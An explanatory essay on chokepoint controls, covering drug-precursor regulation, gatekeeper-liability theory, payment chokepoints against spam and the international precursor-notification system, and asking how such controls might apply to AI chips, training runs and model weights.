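# Chokepoint controls on dangerous inputs, and whether they can govern AI

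## What a chokepoint control is

A chokepoint control is a law that limits a harm by regulating the supply of something people need to cause it. The chokepoint is a stage in the supply chain where most of this input must pass through a few firms or sites. The law requires the firms at that stage to check their customers, keep records, report suspicious orders or refuse to sell. Governments use such controls on drug ingredients, nuclear material and, in some countries, guns. The United States now also restricts sales of the chips developers use to train artificial intelligence (AI), though researchers disagree about how far such controls can govern AI.

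A case from the chemical trade shows what a chokepoint control requires of a seller. Monomethylamine (MMA) is an industrial chemical and also a precursor for methamphetamine. A precursor is a chemical that becomes part of a finished drug or explosive. In 2010 Taminco, a chemical company in Allentown, Pennsylvania, had orders for six loads of MMA, each of about 16,800 kilograms. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA, 2015) found that Taminco had not obtained the required identification from the customers. The customers were in Mexico, and some of the shipments disappeared without Taminco reporting it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Allentown Company Sentenced For Violating Procedures Related To Chemical Shipments*. Taminco pleaded guilty to six counts in 2015 and paid $860,374 in criminal penalties and a civil fine of $475,000.

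Suppose the same order arrived today. Any export of more than one kilogram of MMA is a regulated transaction, as the U.S. Department of Justice (2015) noted in its charges against Taminco, so the rules would clearly apply. Under *21 U.S.C. § 830*, which covers "listed" chemicals (those on the government's control list), the seller must identify the buyer, and the buyer must present proof of identity. DEA's *Proof of Identity* (2023) tells sellers to check a domestic firm's business licence, online presence and location, and to make a good-faith search of trade directories and public information for a foreign firm. The seller must also keep a record that officials can inspect and copy. DEA's *Reporting Regulated Transactions Involving Listed Chemicals* explains that if the quantity is extraordinary, or the buyer wants to pay or take delivery in an unusual way, the seller must tell the local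 DEA office as soon as practicable and follow up in writing within 15 days.

European sellers have similar duties. *Regulation (EC) No 273/2004* (2004) requires them to notify the authorities immediately of unusual orders that suggest diversion, which is the movement of a controlled good from lawful trade to a forbidden user or use. Customers for the more tightly controlled chemicals must also declare in writing what they will use them for. A certified copy of that declaration accompanies the most sensitive chemicals in transit, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2013/1258* (2013).

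The chemical industry was not used to these requirements. Gene Haislip ran the DEA's diversion office when the first US chemical control law took effect in 1989. In an interview for Frontline's *The Meth Epidemic*, he recalled a meeting where a representative of a well-known chemical house said that firms took orders by telephone and did not know who was calling. Haislip replied that they would no longer be doing business that way.

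### What a law can target

The obvious way for a legislature to reduce methamphetamine is to outlaw the harmful act, and *21 U.S.C. §841* makes it a crime to manufacture or distribute a controlled drug. A law can also target possession of the means. Holding a listed chemical with intent to make a drug is a crime in itself. Under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction 12.14, which federal courts in the western states use, prosecutors must prove that intent but need not show that the defendant knew the chemical was on a list.

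The law can also target supply. The harsher approach is to punish a seller who had "reasonable cause to believe" that the chemical would be used to make a drug. Under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction 12.15, jurors consider what the particular defendant knew and how sophisticated the defendant was, so they may expect more of a chemical wholesaler than of a corner shop. The milder approach is to impose duties like those Taminco broke, under which the seller's beliefs about the drug trade hardly matter. Prosecutors had to prove only that the company had failed to identify its Mexican buyers and report missing goods, not that anyone in Allentown suspected the buyers of anything.

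A legislature may regulate chemical companies rather than the people making a drug partly because supervising a few suppliers costs less than policing many users. Timing also matters. A law against making the drug usually applies only after someone has made it, and a law against possessing the chemical is hard to apply because the chemical also has innocent uses. The order for the chemical comes before either offense, and it goes to a firm with an address, account books and a business to lose.

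For some harms, punishment afterwards is not much use. In February 2011, a chemical supplier told the FBI about a suspicious attempt to buy concentrated phenol, which has lawful uses but can also be used to make an explosive. The buyer, Khalid Aldawsari, was a student in Texas who already had the two acids the recipe called for and was researching targets. A court sentenced him to life in prison before he had hurt anyone, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi Student Sentenced to Life in Prison* (2012) recounts. The prosecutor said Aldawsari might well have gone undetected if private citizens had not spoken up.

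Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make the same case for AI. They expect laws on the use of AI systems, but they doubt such laws alone could prevent the worst harms, because a copy of a finished system can run on fairly little hardware and nobody can reliably find every copy. They cite existing controls on chemical-weapon precursors and nuclear material as precedents for controlling inputs.

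### Six conditions for a suitable input

Controlling an input burdens everyone who buys it, and most buyers are harmless. Whether the control is worth that burden depends on the input, and six conditions matter most.

1. *The harm is hard to do without the input.* In the early 1980s traffickers were flying counterfeit Quaaludes, a sedative pill, out of Colombia by the ton. Colombia did not produce methaqualone, the active powder. Haislip traced the powder to Hungary and then to other countries, persuaded them one by one to stop the exports, and by his own account finished the trade. He is not a neutral witness to his own campaign, but the weak point he found was real, since a pill press is no use without the powder.

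2. *Few firms supply it.* In the 1990s nine factories made the world's ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, the cold-remedy ingredients that producers turn into methamphetamine, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which was relaying reporting by The Oregonian. Phenol is a counterexample. When the first supplier asked Aldawsari too many questions, he cancelled and ordered from another company.

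3. *Suppliers can exclude buyers.* A firm that declines to ship a drum keeps that drum out of the buyer's hands, barring theft or resale. A published idea is different. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

4. *Officials can measure quantities.* A one-kilogram threshold works because anybody can weigh a chemical and compare the result with the paperwork. Measurement also works across borders. INCB, the International Narcotics Control Board, runs a system through which an exporting country can warn the importing country before a precursor shipment leaves. In 2024 it monitored nearly 28,000 shipments, amounting to 32,000 tons and 5 billion litres.

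5. *Lawful users can bear the burden.* Haislip thought methamphetamine especially well suited to chemical control because its main ingredients were few and had few legitimate uses. Many other chemicals fail this test. The drafters of *Regulation (EC) No 273/2004* knew that drug makers also used a large number of widely traded substances, but judged that licences and paperwork for all of them would be an "unnecessary obstacle to trade".

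6. *Substitutes are poor.* Substitution means replacing a controlled input with another input, method or source that the control does not cover. In Europe, criminal networks have turned to what the European Commission calls designer precursors, chemicals with no known legitimate use outside research and innovation. A law that works by listing individual substances copes badly with this. The Commission proposed a replacement for the EU's two precursor regulations in December 2025, as Bąkowski (2026), in *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors*, reports.

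Needing an input is different from having no substitute for it, because producers may find substitutes over time. An input can be essential to the recipe producers use today and replaceable a year after a law makes it scarce. When Aldawsari had trouble buying phenol, he emailed himself instructions for making it.

Meeting one condition can also undermine another. During the negotiations over the first US chemical law, the makers of cold and allergy pills objected to the burden, and Haislip agreed to leave finished medicines out. The exemption made the law tolerable to lawful users but left traffickers a substitute, and once bulk ephedrine powder became hard to get, they bought ephedrine and pseudoephedrine tablets instead. Haislip later called the concession a mistake, though he still thought it had been reasonable at the time.

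### After the first sale

So far the gatekeeper has only had to decide whether to sell. How much control that decision gives the gatekeeper depends on what happens to the input after the sale.

Chemicals get used up. A producer who turns a drum of MMA into methamphetamine has to go back to a supplier for another drum to make the next batch. A gatekeeper who misses one bad order can therefore still catch the next one. A stricter rule also takes effect fairly quickly, once illicit producers use up the stocks they already have.

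Guns and AI chips last for years and can pass through many owners. Even a perfect check on the first buyer gives the authorities no information about later owners, and a new rule on sales doesn't recover items already sold. Controlling a durable input therefore requires tracking it after it is sold, through serial numbers, resale records or inspections. In 2023, the magazine Asterisk outlined such a system for AI chips. Manufacturers already mark each chip with a unique number that is hard to remove. A registry would match these numbers to owners, record every transfer, and keep track of damaged and retired chips.

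Durable goods at least stay countable. A smuggled chip doesn't multiply, and while one person is using its full capacity, nobody else can use it. Controls on chips also benefit from older chips becoming less useful relative to what leading developers have. Sastry and colleagues report that the computation used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months between 2010 and early 2023. At that rate, a fixed stock of old chips falls further behind the leading developers each year.

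A computer file has none of these limits. Anyone who has it can make any number of copies at almost no cost, and recovering one copy does not remove the others. A control on model weights, the file that holds a finished AI model, therefore has to succeed before the first leak, because afterward there may be no supplier left to supervise. A company that loses its weights once may lose control of them for good, whereas a chemical seller who makes one mistake loses a shipment.

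### Chips, training runs and weights

Knowing how developers make a model helps show where a chokepoint in AI might lie. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions. A network's response to a question or picture depends on its weights, a long list of adjustable numbers. The weights start out useless. The developer feeds in an example, often a piece of text with the next word hidden, measures how wrong the network's answer is, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the answer less wrong. Repeating this over an enormous body of data produces a network that can write, program and answer questions. The whole computation is called a training run.

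Training an AI model takes a huge number of simple arithmetic operations, each called a FLOP. The Asterisk article estimated that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that is tiny by present standards, would have kept about 10,000 laptops busy for a month, even if they could be made to work together. Developers instead use thousands of AI chips, which each do many operations at once and are wired together in a data centre so that they can exchange results quickly. Sastry and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 20,000 H100s, a chip from the American company Nvidia, would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide. When they wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing such chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depended on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, could build.

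A training run needs chips and produces weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model with ordinary software and far fewer chips than training took. Sastry and colleagues put the number at perhaps a few dozen for one copy of a large model in 2024. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell the model's answers, or publish them as an open-weight model for anyone to download. People who have the weights can also train the model a little further at low cost, which may remove the safety behaviour the developer put in.

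A government can impose controls at each stage. It can license the sale of chips, much as it licenses uranium. It can require reports of large training runs, but because a run is an event rather than something people buy, the duty to report has to fall on the developer who carries it out or the data centre owner who rents out the machines. It can also require companies to guard their weights or limit who can use them.

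These stages meet the six conditions to different degrees. Sastry and colleagues scored chips "high" for how easily outsiders can detect them, measure them and deny people access to them, and for how few firms supply them. Trained models scored "high" only for the small number of suppliers, and "low" for detection and measurement. These scores are the judgement of researchers arguing for controls on chips, and they leave out the burden on lawful users and the quality of substitutes. The paper later covers both among the risks, which include harm to privacy, better algorithms that need less computation, and small specialised models that never needed much. Chips are also harder to control because they are further removed from the harm. A stolen set of weights may be directly dangerous, whereas a rack of H100s can train a chatbot, a weather model or a system that helps design a pathogen, and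 the purchase order looks the same in each case.

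## Why supervising a few suppliers costs less than policing many users

The standard theory of when to hold one party liable for another's wrongdoing comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), he used the term "gatekeeper liability" for penalties on private parties who could disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. He was thinking mainly of accountants and lawyers, whose clients often need their help to commit fraud. An auditor who refuses to sign false accounts, for example, may stop a fraudulent share sale before the police hear of it.

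Huang's 2023 dissertation on gatekeepers explains why a state without them can't rely only on raising the penalty for the crime itself. Some offenders have no money to pay a fine, and prison is expensive. If a minor offence already carries the maximum sentence, an offender also has no reason to stop short of a worse offence. The state therefore has to catch more people, which also costs money. A firm that already deals with the offender may be able to spot the crime earlier and more cheaply.

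Kraakman gave four conditions for using gatekeepers, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters it.
2. Private incentives to prevent it are missing or too weak.
3. The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

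The third condition is hard to meet. Zittrain gives the example of Grokster, whose software let people swap music files. Grokster lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but the ruling had no practical effect on the use of such software, because newer programs connected users directly and often had no central site for a court to shut down.

Kraakman also distinguished the jobs a gatekeeper might do. A "bouncer" turns away customers who fail a simple test, and a "whistleblower" tells the authorities about suspicious ones. A chemical company does both when it refuses a buyer without identification and reports an unusually large order. A "chaperone", such as an accountant, knows clients well enough to watch and influence what they do over time. Chaperoning takes far more work, and a company that ships a drum of chemicals to a stranger cannot do it.

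### A rough model of cost and effect

Most of the saving from supplier control comes from the numbers of people involved:

*Cost of control at the supplier = (number of suppliers × cost of supervising each) + burden on lawful buyers*

*Cost of control at the user = number of users × cost of detecting each*

"Users" here means the people who misuse the input. Cost is only half the question, since a cheap control may also achieve very little. The fraction of the illicit supply that a supplier control removes is roughly:

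*Fraction removed = share passing the chokepoint × share of illicit orders stopped × share not replaced*

Here is an example with invented numbers. A country has 20,000 illicit drug producers, and finding each one costs the police $25,000, so finding them all would cost $500 million. Ten factories make the precursor, and supervising them costs $2 million each per year. Lawful buyers lose another $30 million to paperwork and delay, so control at the factories costs $50 million in total, a tenth as much.

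Suppose that 90% of the illicit supply passes through the ten factories and that the factories stop 80% of illicit orders. The control then blocks 72% of the supply. The final reduction depends on how much of this loss the producers can make up through substitution.

| Share of the loss that producers replace | Fraction of supply removed | Cost per percentage point removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | $0.8 million |
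| 50% | 36% | $1.4 million |
| 90% | 7% | $6.9 million |

If finding all 20,000 producers would end the trade, policing users would cost $5 million for each percentage point cut from it. Supervising suppliers costs the same for a given reduction when producers replace about 86% of what they lose, and costs more when they replace 90%. This comparison favors policing because it ignores the new producers who would probably take over from some of those arrested.

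Tighter checks barely help once replacement is this high. If the factories stopped every illicit order instead of 80% of them, the fraction removed would rise only from 7% to 9%. A government in this position would do better to look for the substitute and try to control it.

In the model, replacement is a fixed share, but it usually grows over time. The same control might cut the supply by 65% in its first months and by only 7% two years later.

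### Nine factories and thousands of laboratories

Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine are a nearly ideal case for the first formula. Nine factories in Germany, the Czech Republic, India and China made the world's supply, according to Correctional News. At the other end of the trade, Banderas News (2005) put the market for Mexico's largest methamphetamine laboratories at 1.3 million users.

Nobody had a reliable count of the laboratories in between, because officials can only count the ones they find. The National Drug Intelligence Center's *Methamphetamine Drug Threat Assessment* (2005) inferred from seizures that US production was expanding, but could not conclusively estimate how much was being made. Mother Jones' *Crystal Math* (2013) gives an estimate that the laboratories affected 21,000 children between 2002 and 2011, which suggests that there were thousands of laboratories.

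Many of these laboratories were tiny. According to Banderas News, David Nahmias, then a federal prosecutor in Georgia, said that 50 home laboratories produced less than half of one Mexican shipment. Police could close many home laboratories without much affecting the supply. The large Mexican laboratories were harder for American police to reach, but they needed huge quantities of the factories' product to operate.

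Correctional News reported that the DEA was spending about $20 million a year to track ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, compared with $700 million for destroying coca plants in South America. The comparison illustrates the difference between watching a few factories and searching for a crop that many farmers can grow. It doesn't show that factory control is 35 times more efficient, because the two sums concern different drugs and measure spending rather than results. The $20 million also leaves out what the controls cost companies and their customers.

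Supervising even nine factories was not simple, because none of them was in the United States. Over 18 months ending in 1995, the DEA worked with foreign officials to block or seize an estimated 200 tons of ephedrine on its way to traffickers. Supervising a factory abroad therefore includes the work of persuading its government to help, and how difficult that is may depend on matters unrelated to drugs.

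The cost advantage of supervising suppliers can disappear further down the supply chain, where there are more of them. When a federal law made the DEA responsible for vetting distributors of pseudoephedrine products in 1997, more than 3,000 companies applied for licences. Many were self-employed wholesalers who supplied snacks and novelties to small shops, according to The Oregonian's *Letter of the law becomes law enforcement by letter* (2004). In the worked example, supervising 3,000 distributors, each at a tenth of the cost of supervising a factory, would cost $600 million a year, more than policing the users.

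Producers can also replace a controlled input. Methamphetamine makers switched to ephedrine after strict regulation of P2P, an earlier ingredient, as Shaw (2010) told the US Senate's drug caucus.

### The banks behind spam

Replacement is hard to measure in a drug market because traffickers don't tell researchers where they buy their chemicals. It is easier to measure in email spam, where sellers take orders from strangers, so researchers can place orders and trace the payments. The controlled input here is a service, card payment processing, and the gatekeeper is the seller's bank. In a note posted to the journalist Declan McCullagh's mailing list, the legal researcher Seth Belzley argued that payment firms would probably be the most effective gatekeepers against some online crimes (McCullagh, 2005, *How to regulate the Net?*).

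Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, tested the idea by tracing spam sales from the email to the delivery. They collected nearly a billion web links, mostly from spam, over three months of 2010. They picked out the sites selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and counterfeit software, and made more than 100 purchases. One email advertising Viagra came from a network of hijacked computers and led to a web address registered in Russia. The shop ran on a machine in Brazil, the payment page was in Turkey, and the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai, in India.

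Each link in this chain might have been a chokepoint. Levchenko and colleagues compared the links by what it would cost a seller to replace each one and how much revenue the seller would lose in the meantime. Almost 40% of the spam-advertised web addresses came from one Russian registrar, but a new address could cost less than a dollar. Thousands of firms could host the shop. Only three banks, however, handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods, and the researchers could not find a payment provider willing to open a new account for such a seller in under five days.

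The number of firms doesn't show how easily they can be replaced. The 76 purchases with payment records went through 13 banks, and the physical goods came from 13 suppliers. Levchenko and colleagues saw no clear bottleneck among the suppliers, because plenty of others could probably have shipped the same pills. Few other banks, however, would knowingly take on these customers. The researchers kept ordering for another four months, and although many sellers changed banks, only one new bank appeared.

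Brand owners and card networks then began to act on this weakness. Visa tightened its rules in 2011 and raised the fines for banks that served sellers of counterfeits. A brand owner could place an undercover order, and the card network would identify the seller's bank and demand that it deal with the account. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales operations, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software, over two years and 429 successful orders. They also obtained records of which payment accounts had drawn complaints, so they could see what happened after the complaints.

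When an account with a complaint closed, the seller's next successful sale went through a different bank in 69% of cases, compared with about 45% when an account closed without a complaint. Only 21% of the accounts with complaints had no later successful purchase, against 18% of the others. On these figures, complaints forced sellers to change banks much more often than they stopped them from selling.

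The averages combine two trades with very different results. In software, 6 of the 16 accounts with complaints had no successor, while in medicines only 4 of 32 did. These are small numbers, but McCoy and colleagues also found announcements in which software sellers told their partners that they were shutting down, and a member of a Russian-language forum reported that all the programs selling counterfeit software had closed. One software manufacturer had targeted every such program and then each new account the program opened, so a bank that took on one of these sellers could expect trouble almost immediately. The campaign against medicines was less consistent, and the trade was larger and more profitable.

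Two software sellers survived by dropping the products of the company that was complaining, while still illegally selling software from firms that had not complained. Other sellers disguised their payments. In 2010 about 90% of the medicine sales carried the correct category code, but by the last two months of the study close to 70% carried a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries. McCoy and colleagues also found a software seller taking money through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.

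A seller who found another bank could still lose money. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller forced to switch banks could lose more than $1 million. Some pharmacies started requiring photo identification to keep out undercover buyers, but this also drove away real customers. A marketer for one of these pharmacies complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through. The removal formula leaves out these losses, so it understates how much a control hurts a business that stays open.

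Customers may also decline to follow a seller to a new payment method. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied the leaked customer database of vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee by flooding them with traffic. After researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, vDOS moved to Bitcoin, but customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch.

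A control sometimes makes an input more expensive without cutting it off. Google (2015) reported that it had raised the black-market price of a Google account by 30–40% by studying how criminals registered accounts in bulk. An increase of that size may be enough to end a business with thin margins, but a rich one can still buy the accounts.

### Who pays for a cheap control

In the worked example, lawful buyers bear $30 million of the $50 million cost through delays and paperwork, so that amount would not appear in a government budget. The companies' spending on staff and record-keeping would add to the total, but the simple model leaves it out. Officials who describe a supplier control as cheap may be counting only the government's costs.

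Kraakman's framework includes the costs to innocent third parties, which can be substantial even when nobody intends them. Under Visa's 2011 rules, a bank taking on new high-risk online merchants needed $100 million in equity capital. Online pharmacies fell into this category, and McCoy and colleagues found from brokers' forums that new accounts for them had become extremely hard to get. Lawful pharmacies presumably had fewer banks to choose from as well.

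Heavy penalties make this problem worse. A company that serves a criminal may face a ruinous fine, while turning away an honest customer loses it only the profit on one sale, and the customer bears the rest of the harm. If the company can't easily tell the two apart, it has good reason to refuse both. A website that is liable for its users' posts may likewise take down lawful ones to be safe, as Wu describes in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*.

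Better technology can reduce the cost of telling customers apart. Spier and Van Loo (2024) argue that online platforms can now use automated monitoring to prevent harm, so there is no longer an economic case for broadly shielding them from liability. This argument is strongest where the firm already holds the relevant data, and weaker for a chemical seller who has to find out whether a warehouse abroad belongs to a paint company.

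### When refusing costs a sale

A company that doesn't expect to be caught is tempted to fill suspicious orders. Suppose an order would earn $50,000 in profit and the penalty for filling it is $1 million. A seller who cares only about money will fill it if the chance of a penalty is below 5%. The duty to refuse conflicts most with the interest in selling when orders are large, and large orders also add the most to the illicit supply.

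Banks can earn a lot from customers that other banks turn away. McCoy and colleagues report that an ordinary shop might pay under 2% of its revenue for card processing, while a provider that serves risky merchants might charge 10% or more. The provider can also hold back some of a merchant's revenue to cover fines, so the merchant bears part of the penalty.

Spier and Van Loo likewise point out that platforms have financial incentives to allow bad actors. The outside firms that companies hire to verify their conduct have the same problem, because corporate insiders choose these firms and don't necessarily want strict ones, according to *Compliance Gatekeepers*. The chipmaker Nvidia has a similar conflict when it checks the buyers of its AI chips, since its revenue comes from them.

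Companies can also resist the duty before it becomes law, as the makers of cold pills did when they won their exemption from the first US chemical law. Mother Jones compares pseudoephedrine sales of about $605 million with methamphetamine's estimated social cost of $23.4 billion. A control that prevented only a small part of that cost could be worth more to the public than all the sales. But the drug companies would lose the sales, and the benefits would go to other people. A reporter told Frontline that making cold medicine harder to sell was unpopular in the industry, which was worth about $3 billion.

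Kraakman's theory allows for this conflict, since weak private incentives are one of his reasons for imposing liability. But liability changes a firm's behaviour only if its failures are likely to be discovered, which often happens when the police catch one of its customers. Huang concludes that if a government catches fewer offenders and punishes them more harshly, a gatekeeper whose job is to block offenders has less reason to do so, because its failures are less likely to be found out. For gatekeepers who only report suspicions, the effect could go either way, because each report now exposes the offender to a harsher punishment and so deters more.

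A government that adopts supplier controls to save money on policing could therefore weaken them. One way to avoid this is to test the gatekeepers directly. The undercover orders in the spam campaign cost a few tens of dollars each, and they could expose a careless bank without anyone arresting a customer.

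## Listed chemicals and how producers get round the list

In March 2025, officials stopped a three-ton shipment of 1-boc-4-piperidone, a precursor of the synthetic opioid fentanyl, before traffickers could get it. They caught it through the International Narcotics Control Board's system for warning importing countries. The chemical could have made between 1.4 and 3.3 tons of fentanyl, according to the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026). Mishra, in *UN drug alert stops shipment*, equates that to 700 million to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses of about two milligrams each.

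### One shipment through the system

The system rests on the 1988 UN Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances, which 191 states have joined. Article 12 covers the chemicals, which are listed in Table I and Table II. By the end of 2024 the tables held 51 chemicals, according to INCB's *Precursors* (2025).

Adding a chemical to the tables takes months. INCB recommends the listing, the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes on it, and it takes effect 180 days after the Secretary-General informs governments. The Commission voted to list 1-boc-4-piperidone on 19 March 2024, and the listing took effect on 3 December, only about three months before officials stopped the three tons. A year earlier, the same order would have been subject only to individual countries' own rules.

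The treaty binds governments, and each government writes its own rules for companies. In January 2003 Canada began to license the firms that make, package and distribute ephedrine and pseudoephedrine (Giommoni, 2024, *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*). Six months later it added identity checks like those in the US and customer declarations like those in Europe. Under the US law of 1989, a company must tell the government at least 15 days before a large import or export. Officials can then suspend the deal or bar the customer.

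The threshold for a large transaction depends on the chemical. In 1996 the United States set a wholesale threshold of one kilogram for ephedrine. The threshold for exports of methyl isobutyl ketone, a solvent with many industrial uses that cocaine producers also use, is 500 gallons. A lower threshold would overwhelm officials with reports of ordinary trade. Buyers can split an order to stay below a threshold, so the system also relies on sellers to notice and report unusual patterns.

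Officials in the exporting country can also compare an order with what the importing country needs. INCB collects estimates of each country's lawful annual requirements for ephedrine, pseudoephedrine and two other precursors, and 185 governments have supplied at least one estimate. If a country that needs 100 kilograms a year orders a ton, officials should ask why. But some estimates are more than ten years old, and several countries have given figures far above what they import.

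The last check before goods leave is advance notice to the importing country. Article 12 lets a government demand this notice for shipments to its territory, and exporting countries must then provide it. By November 2024, 122 governments had done so. The notices go through INCB's system, PEN Online, which began in 2006. If the importing country replies that a deal looks wrong, the exporting country can hold the goods. Mishra reports that in 2025 more than 190 countries and territories cooperated through the system, which covered over 34,000 planned shipments.

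Notices help only if someone reads them, and recipients have viewed about 85% of the roughly 500,000 sent since 2006, according to INCB. If the same rate held in 2025, about 5,000 notices went unread that year. Reading them may not be enough to prevent diversion. INCB's report for 2024 describes the suspected diversion of 500 kilograms each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine on the way from Europe to Africa, after the exporter's government had sent the proper notice. Governments also share little about the orders they block. Only nine gave INCB information on stopped shipments for 2023, and they had stopped most of those for administrative reasons.

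This system was well suited to stopping the three-ton shipment, which was one large order of a listed chemical. It is harder to judge how much stopping the shipment affected the fentanyl supply, because the buyer may have found another seller or switched to an unlisted chemical.

The European Union applies similar controls to explosives precursors, but the main worry there is an individual shopper rather than a laboratory that orders by the ton. Regulation (EU) 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bars members of the public from buying certain chemicals above a set concentration. For example, anyone can buy dilute hydrogen peroxide, but a private buyer needs a licence for concentrations above 12%, and only some member states offer one. Businesses can still buy stronger solutions for their trade. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.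 A limit on concentration suits this problem better than a limit on quantity because a bomb needs far less material than a drug business does.

### Do the controls reduce the drug supply?

The fullest evidence comes from a systematic review by Giommoni, Jepsen and Murray (2025), *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* They searched 13 databases and found 26 studies that met their standards, covering 37 interventions in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Australia and the Czech Republic. Nearly all the studies used interrupted time series, a method in which researchers estimate the trend in a measure such as monthly hospital admissions before a new rule, then test whether the measure departs from that trend afterwards. The better studies also track a comparison series, such as heroin admissions when the rule covers methamphetamine ingredients. The rule shouldn't change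 heroin admissions, so if they fall along with methamphetamine admissions, something else is probably responsible.

The review counts 14 of the 37 interventions as effective:

| Target of the intervention | Number | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |
| Closure of a company that was diverting chemicals | 2 | 2 |

Some of the effects were very large, though they varied a great deal in how long they lasted:

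| Intervention | Drug | Reported effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical law, 1989 | Heroin | Price up 93%, purity down 40% | 2–5 years |
| US chemical law, 1989 | Cocaine | Price up 36%, seizures down 28% | 1–2 years |
| US chemical law, 1989 | Methamphetamine | Hospital admissions in California down 35% | Up to 3 years |
| US sodium permanganate rule, 2006 | Cocaine | Price up 100%, past-year use down 32% | At least 7 years |
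| Closure of a Mexican supplier, 2007 | Methamphetamine | Treatment admissions in Mexico down 56% | Into 2008 |

Methamphetamine usually recovered fastest. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that its producers can change recipes and move laboratories fairly easily, whereas heroin and cocaine producers have fewer substitute chemicals and cannot relocate as easily.

Wholesale controls did better because they reached the large producers. Laboratories that make methamphetamine by the ton don't buy their ingredients from pharmacies, so limits on cold pills don't affect them. Even the retail rules that the review counts as effective often reduced only the number of small laboratories. Police in Mississippi found 63% fewer laboratories after the state restricted pharmacy sales in 2005. When the state began to require a prescription in 2010, the number fell again, by at least half, but the price of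 methamphetamine did not change. Across the states that passed such laws, laboratory seizures fell by 36% with no detectable change in price, arrests or consumption. The laws may still have been worthwhile, because fewer home laboratories means fewer children living beside toxic chemicals.

The count overstates the difference between wholesale and retail controls. The US law of 1995, for example, tightened reporting by chemical suppliers and set rules for shops, so its effects don't fit neatly into either category. Wholesale controls also failed when they covered the wrong product. A 2005 US rule on mixtures containing acetic anhydride, a chemical used to make heroin, had no measurable effect, probably because heroin producers were using the pure chemical.

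No study in the review deals with fentanyl, and the most recent intervention dates from 2010. Twenty of the 26 studies come from the United States. None of the 26 looks closely at enforcement, so the review cannot show whether the successful rules were better designed or enforced more vigorously. In seven studies, there was a high risk that some other event had affected the results.

The 1989 law shows how serious that last problem can be. It took effect in November. In August a drug syndicate had murdered the leading candidate for the Colombian presidency, and the Colombian and US governments had responded by attacking cocaine production and shipping. Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, point out that cocaine prices then rose sharply and that emergency department visits linked to heroin and marijuana also fell by about a third. Nobody has fully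 explained that fall. Some of the fall in methamphetamine admissions may have had the same unknown cause, and the crackdown may explain much of the rise in cocaine prices that the review credits to the chemical law.

The 2006 cocaine result is even harder to accept. Cocaine producers need an oxidising chemical, and the 1989 law had restricted the usual one, potassium permanganate. Sodium permanganate works as a substitute, and its production and export in the US surged in the early 2000s. The policy researcher James Cunningham and his colleagues found that after the United States regulated sodium permanganate in 2006, the price of cocaine doubled, purity fell by 35%, and use fell by about a third with little or no recovery for years.

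Jonathan Caulkins, who studies drug policy at Carnegie Mellon University, subtitled his commentary on this work "miracle from a black box?" Giommoni and colleagues also quote him calling such findings "unprecedented and wholly unanticipated". The studies link a rule on one chemical to a collapse in cocaine use but don't trace how traffickers ran short. Giommoni and colleagues propose a good test, which is to check prices in Europe. Europe also gets its cocaine from South America, so prices should have jumped there too if the US rule really disrupted production. Until somebody finds that jump, the seven-year effect is weak evidence that other controls would work for as long.

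### The methamphetamine shock of 1995

In 1995 the US authorities closed a supplier that had been diverting chemicals to methamphetamine producers. Giommoni and colleagues report figures from a 2009 study of the effects in California by the economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia. The drug's purity fell by 70 percentage points and its price rose by about $70. Methamphetamine arrests and hospital admissions linked to the drug both fell by 50%, and treatment admissions fell by 35%. The share of arrested people who tested positive for methamphetamine fell by 55%.

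Marijuana, cocaine and heroin use showed no matching change among hospital patients or in arrestees' drug tests, so a general fall in drug use is an unlikely explanation. The price rise lasted only four months, and within 18 months purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels.

A federal law on methamphetamine ingredients also took effect in August 1995. It improved reporting and enforcement, and it covered products in which ephedrine was the only active ingredient, which earlier rules had exempted. The review counts the law and the closure as two successes, but they came within months of each other, and the reported effects look remarkably alike:

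| Outcome | Studies of the closure | Studies of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions, California | −50% | −48% |
| Treatment admissions, California | −35% | −39% |
| Arrests, California | −50% | −51% |
| Purity | −70 points, California | −68 points, continental US |

The researchers appear to have measured one collapse and attributed it to two causes. A comparison with heroin or cocaine can't separate the two, because both the closure and the law should affect only methamphetamine. Monthly data would help if the fall was well under way before August, but after then any effect of the law is mixed with the shortage and recovery that followed the closure.

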